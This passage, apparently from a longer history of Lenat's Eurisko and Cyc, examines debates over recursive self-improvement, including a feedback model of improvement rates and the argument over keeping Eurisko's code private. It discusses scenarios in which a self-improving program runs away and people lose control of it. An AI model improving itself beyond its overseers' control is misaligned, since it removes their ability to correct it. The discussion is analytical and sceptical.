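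The team carried over much of Eurisko's design to Cyc. Cyc's records had slots, each kind of slot had its own record, and the team added a new kind whenever something was awkward to express. The team also planned to reuse Eurisko's check on the speed of a heuristic's two relevance tests, this time to catch people who misunderstood the slots. Representation was still a problem, but Lenat now expected people to solve most of it. The 1985 paper suggested running Cyc overnight, as Lenat had run Eurisko, to look for interesting analogies.

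White_Flame writes that Lenat originally intended Cyc as a "knowledge assistant" to Eurisko's discovery engine, but gives no source. The overnight runs are consistent with this claim. However, the published plans list "autonomous design-discovery engines" as one of several products that might follow if Cyc succeeded, and they don't include Eurisko.

### Discovery kept moving into the future

In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum estimated that a useful base of common sense would need fewer than a million records, about two hundred person-years, $50 million and a decade. Learning by reading would take perhaps another decade. They admitted that the evidence for this timetable was weaker than the evidence for the value of knowledge. *CYC*, a midterm report (Lenat and Guha, 1990), argued that the project might finish within five years. Lenat (1995) still wrote that hand-entered knowledge would let the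 program learn more by reading and machine learning, beginning in the mid-1990s. He recalled that when he and Shepherd started, they thought the project would probably fail but saw "no alternative but to try".

Lenat did have an alternative, the chip work he had planned in 1983, though not one that would have led to common sense.

Cycorp's *Cyc is a revolutionary AI platform* (2021) describes 35 years in which a large team had been "painstakingly identifying" and formalising tens of millions of rules about the world. It offers Cyc to businesses as an alternative to machine learning, which needs large amounts of data and can't explain its results. Tens of millions of rules may not be far from the original estimate of a million records, since each record would have held many facts. The original timetable was further off, because it had people doing most of the writing for only about ten years.

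If Cyc ever made discoveries in the way AM and Eurisko had, Cycorp chose to advertise other achievements. Perhaps Lenat cared less about programs that made discoveries on their own than his early work suggests. In his lecture *Artificial Intelligence as Common Sense Knowledge*, he described his aim as "mental amplification" and compared it to the way cars let people travel faster than their muscles could take them. By that standard Eurisko had already succeeded in a small way, since Lenat said that neither he nor the program could have won the Traveller tournament alone.

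### Lenat's last word on the choice

Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, still defended Cyc's approach a month before Lenat died. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The two men wrote that these models learn to give plausible answers, which are not necessarily correct. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. (This was a model from 2023, and its mistakes are a poor guide to what later ones can do.)

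Lenat and Marcus listed sixteen abilities that a trustworthy AI would need, such as explaining its answers, drawing analogies and revising its beliefs. One was reasoning about its own knowledge and methods, including reviewing finished work to improve its tactics, which is close to what Eurisko did in its post-mortems. Inventing new concepts isn't on the list. They also proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, so Lenat no longer expected hand-written knowledge to be enough by itself.

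Language models are also the best evidence against the order of his 1987 plan, because they acquired broad knowledge by training on text, without starting from a hand-built base. Lenat and Feigenbaum had included "If only our neural net were big enough" in a list of wishes that they said would not come true. But they had claimed only that entering knowledge by hand was the fastest method in the 1980s, when nobody had the computers or digital text to train such a model. Lenat also wanted knowledge that a program could reason with step by step and trace to its sources, and he and Marcus argued that language models did not provide this.

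Later researchers have found Lenat's criticisms more useful than his system. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) builds on his list of sixteen desiderata and agrees that language models are still unreliable. It also describes the reception of Cyc outside Cycorp as "lukewarm", possibly because the system is closed. Cyc fell well short of the prediction Lenat and his colleagues made in 1985, that its size would attract other researchers to write their programs inside it.

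None of this settles whether Lenat was right about why Eurisko became less productive. One test would be to run its heuristics with Cyc's knowledge and see whether they produced useful concepts for longer. Anyone can now run Eurisko, but Cyc is proprietary, so outsiders would need Cycorp's help to run this test.

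## Eurisko in arguments about recursive self-improvement

In late 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated on a blog how fast a self-improving AI system could overtake people. People in the debate called a sudden runaway gain "foom". Yudkowsky and Hanson also debated whether Eurisko slowed down because it knew too little, as Lenat believed. Their essays later appeared together as a book.

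In "Recursion, Magic", Yudkowsky wrote that Eurisko might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. It could change even the rules that changed its rules, which he thought made it more recursive than human beings or natural selection. But its improvements did not lead to enough new ones, and it "ran out of steam". He blamed the quality of its edits, which were either blind or produced by simple rules. He thought Eurisko lacked "insight", by which he meant the abstract knowledge that lets people skip most of a search.

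Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was ignoring Lenat's own theory, which Hanson found quite plausible. He summarised it in his essay "I Heart Cyc", which *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes. According to Hanson, Lenat concluded from Eurisko that "architecture is overrated" and that AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little. Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if Lenat was anywhere near right. Developers of large language models instead drew the models' knowledge from text.

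Eurisko's history fits both explanations because they overlap. A program that knew more about programming would make fewer blind edits, and an observer might call the difference insight.

### The feedback model

Yudkowsky's claim that Eurisko's improvements did not lead to enough others comes down to one number, k, the average number of further improvements that each improvement leads to. (In nuclear physics, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes.)

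Suppose a program starts with 100 improvements and k is 0.5. Those lead to 50 more, which lead to 25, and so on. Call the total S. Multiplying the whole series by k gives the same series without its first term, so:

```
S     = 100 + 100k + 100k² + 100k³ + ...
kS    =       100k + 100k² + 100k³ + ...
S − kS = 100
S     = 100 / (1 − k)
```

If k is 0.5, the total is 200. The formula works only if k is below 1, because otherwise the terms never shrink and the total has no limit.

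| k | New in generation 1 | New in generation 5 | New in generation 10 | Total after 10 generations | Final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | under 1 | under 1 | 125 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 3 | under 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 59 | 35 | 686 | 1,000 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1,100 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 110 | 161 | 259 | 1,853 | no limit |

Yudkowsky's own example was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs so that they run faster. If a compiler makes itself 20 per cent faster, it has time to find more speedups on its next pass. On generous assumptions, with k equal to 0.2, it will be 24 per cent faster than the original after that pass and 24.8 per cent faster after another, but never more than 25 per cent faster.

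The table also shows why it is easy to misjudge a program early on. After one generation, a k of 0.9 gives 90 improvements and a k of 1.1 gives 110, a difference that could be due to luck. After ten generations, the first process is dying out and the second is growing quickly.

According to a summary of Yudkowsky's December 2008 essay *Recursive Self-Improvement*, he concluded that a process applied to itself should either flatline or foom, and is very unlikely to progress at a human pace. In the model, this follows if the program is left entirely alone and k is constant, because steady progress would need k to stay almost exactly at 1.

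But Lenat intervened in Eurisko's work. Suppose he had added 10 improvements by hand in every generation, and each improvement had led to an average of k more in the next. With a k of 0.5, the number of new improvements per generation would have risen from 10 to 15 to 17.5 and levelled off at 20. With a k of 0.9, it would have levelled off at 100. In either case, the program would look productive while its author worked on it, and the improvements would die away after he stopped. Eurisko's history fits this pattern, but it would also fit a program with a higher k that people had stopped running.

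The value of k can also change, falling as a program uses up the easy improvements or rising if the program learns to make better ones. Yudkowsky later wrote a long report about the returns on reinvesting gains in intelligence, and still called the subject an open problem there.

### Why Eurisko's counts cannot give k

Lenat's fullest count comes from mathematics, where Eurisko started with 50 heuristics and found 11 valuable new ones. If those 61 would have produced no more, then k, the average number of new heuristics each one led to, would be 11/61, or about 0.18, far below the threshold.

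The calculation depends on an assumption that nobody can check, because Lenat stopped after about 500 hours and doesn't say how many of the heuristics had been used enough to produce anything. If only 10 had, and those 10 produced all 11 new ones, k would be 1.1. The count of 11 is therefore consistent with either a process that is dying out or one that is growing.

How much Eurisko improved itself also depends on what counts as an improvement. According to the log of 20 March 1981, it wrote five new versions of H1, the rule for specialising actions that are only occasionally useful, in one night. A count of all new heuristics would include all five, but a count of useful ones might include none of them.

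Most useful heuristics would not belong in the count either. For example, the advice to choose nearly extreme values helped Eurisko design ships but not write heuristics. Hanson and Yudkowsky had a similar disagreement about office computers. Hanson asked whether modern tools had really made office workers only 10 per cent more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that the relevant gain was the part that went into making still better tools. For Eurisko, that part would come from rules such as the ban on replacing AND with OR, but Lenat doesn't report how many later improvements that ban led to.

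Lenat's statement that the hit rate for new heuristics rose is not enough to determine k, which also depends on how many attempts each improvement leads to. If an improvement leads to 100 attempts and 1 per cent succeed, k is 1, but if it leads to two attempts and 25 per cent succeed, k is only 0.5. Lenat gives neither the number of attempts nor the success rate. His morning reviews also decided which heuristics survived to produce others, so even a complete family tree of the heuristics would describe Lenat and Eurisko working together.

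### Whether the program improved itself at all

Some people doubt that Eurisko's reported success was real. *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, called it laughable that nobody had reproduced a supposed breakthrough in almost thirty years. The post asked whether Eurisko might be another Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unconscious movements. A commenter suspected a "mechanical Turk", after the supposed chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside.

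The recovered code makes the second suspicion much less likely, because the program runs and edits its own heuristics. The comparison with Clever Hans is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't require anyone to have cheated. Lenat's morning reviews could have steered Eurisko towards good results without his realising how much he was contributing.

The argument that Eurisko's self-modification worked depends on three claims: that it changed its own rules, that some of the changed rules were better than the originals, and that the better rules helped produce its results. The logs support the first claim. The second rests mainly on Lenat's account of a few cases, such as R26', which gradually replaced the rule it came from. These gains are modest, but a program that only broke itself would not have made them.

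The third premise is the weakest. Another commenter on the 2009 post argued that Eurisko's changes to itself were fairly trivial, and that the Traveller wins were a success in machine learning rather than self-improvement. He wanted to see a substantial body of code written by the program that was useful outside games. He also thought that much the same strategy had won both tournaments, which doesn't fit Lenat's description of the two fleets. Still, in the clearest case of a lesson Eurisko had learned helping it with a new problem, the old and new problems were two versions of the same game.

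Part of this dispute is over what "recursive self-improvement" means. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, two of its researchers compare definitions of the term. Some people use it for any feedback from an AI system's abilities to its further improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, or for a process that needs no people. Eurisko met the loosest definition if Lenat's examples are accurate, but nothing he published shows that it met either of the stricter ones.

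### What the slowdown proves

People who cite Eurisko as a warning against exaggerated hopes or fears usually argue that self-improvement tends to stall, because the program could rewrite itself and its improvements still ran out. Yudkowsky made a limited version of this argument when he wrote that it was harder than that to destroy the world, "as Lenat's experimental test informed us".

Eurisko was an incomplete test of recursive self-improvement. Its edits to its control loop always caused bugs, and Lenat eventually put some code out of its reach. Its failure to take off may therefore be weak evidence about programs that can improve the parts that decide how they search. But those parts may be the hardest for any program to improve, in which case the failed edits are evidence that self-improvement tends to stall. Lenat gave too few details of the bugs for anyone to choose between these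 readings.

Lenat also published no record of how many useful heuristics Eurisko found in each month or year. He still planned more work on the program in 1983, and he blamed its lack of knowledge only after he had started Cyc and had a reason to stress knowledge. The slowdown probably happened, since Lenat had no reason to invent it while he was promoting the program, and he complained of poor results in mathematics. But its timing and steepness are unknown.

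Even a well-documented slowdown would be evidence only about programs like Eurisko. Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed on this, though for different reasons. If the problem was blind edits or too little knowledge, a system with better edits or more knowledge might have a higher k.

Hanson objected more broadly to treating self-modifying programs as a special case. He wrote that many innovations had each opened up something new to deliberate improvement and made other things easier to improve, yet the overall growth rate had very rarely increased. He asked why only changes to a mind's own structure should count as recursive. His objection is a stronger argument against predictions of an explosion than Eurisko is, because it draws on a long history rather than one program.

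### Whether Lenat was right to keep the code private

The 2009 post proposed that LessWrong's programmers rebuild Eurisko as open-source software. Yudkowsky answered that this was "a road that does not lead to Friendly AI, only to AGI". He meant that the project might produce a generally intelligent system, but not one that people could rely on to act well. He was glad that Lenat had not published the code, though he doubted that safety had been Lenat's motive.

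Yudkowsky argued that a safe self-improving system needs precise self-modification, which requires a theory good enough to show what each change will do. Eurisko instead tried whatever seemed to work. He thought people who kept improving such a program might go from harmless results to disaster without knowing how many steps remained, though he did not claim that Eurisko itself was close to becoming dangerous.

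H59 and the rule that called for removing every machine-made heuristic support one premise of this argument, that improvised edits can have effects nobody intended. But neither rule made Eurisko more capable. To be dangerous, a rebuilt program would also need to keep k above 1 for a long period and improve at something that mattered outside the computer. Nobody in the thread offered evidence that Eurisko was close to meeting either condition.

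Other commenters argued against secrecy. One compared it to software security that depends on attackers not knowing how a system works, and thought careful researchers would be better off knowing as much as reckless ones. Another, rwallace, argued that the fear was dangerous because humanity needed much better software to survive in the long run, and the warnings might drive away a young researcher who would have learned something crucial by rebuilding Eurisko.

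A critic split rwallace's argument into six conditions and guessed a probability for each:

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 ≈ 0.00002

The probabilities multiply to about 1 in 50,000. The smallest, 0.01, was the chance that worry about unfriendly AI would seriously disrupt progress. The numbers were guesses, and the method works equally well against the case for secrecy. For secrecy to prevent a disaster, someone would have to rebuild Eurisko, the new program would have to keep improving, people would have to lose control of it, and this would have to be impossible without Lenat's code. Multiplying those probabilities would also give a very small number.

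A commenter in an online discussion that wodow started remembers Yudkowsky saying that Lenat should have seen a non-zero chance of a runaway when he first switched Eurisko on. This is only one person's recollection, but the point is reasonable, since a harmless outcome doesn't prove that Lenat could have predicted it. It supports caution before the first run, but not withholding the code of a program that had already slowed down.

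Eurisko's code has been publicly available since 2023, and no disaster has followed. This is weak evidence about the original risk, because few people have worked on the code and anyone who wants a self-improving system now has better places to start. The harm from secrecy is easier to see, since it kept outsiders from checking Lenat's claims for forty years.

### The question in late 2026

Large language models now propose many of the edits in self-improving systems, and their training on huge amounts of human code gives them a source of good guesses that Eurisko lacked. Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, reports that a system called AIDE² found seven improvements to the software around its language model in eight days of running by itself. Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), which begins its history with Eurisko, adds that nobody has shown the improved AIDE² to be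 better at making the next improvement. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes a model that edited the numbers storing what it had learned and raised its score on a mathematics test from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent. Every session started from the original model, so no gain could build on another. Both experiments show that useful edits are possible, but neither measures k.

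In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate the strength of a larger loop, in which better models help researchers find better algorithms, which make better models. As with k, the loop sustains an acceleration by itself only if its strength is above 1. They estimate that this would require research productivity to rise by at least 15 per cent for each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI over a period in which the company's models rose about 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, which gives a loop strength of roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high, but also that the loop is getting stronger.

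Newer figures show rapid progress but don't settle whether the self-improvement loop has passed the threshold of 1. According to Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, METR estimated in November that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast as before, and that AI might account for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. OpenAI reported that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) notes the company's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, shows mathematically that progress can be fast below the threshold, for example because a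 laboratory adds computers or staff, and that a loop above it can look ordinary at first. Distinguishing the two cases would take measurements across several generations of models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful for its estimate, so outsiders can't check that part of the calculation.
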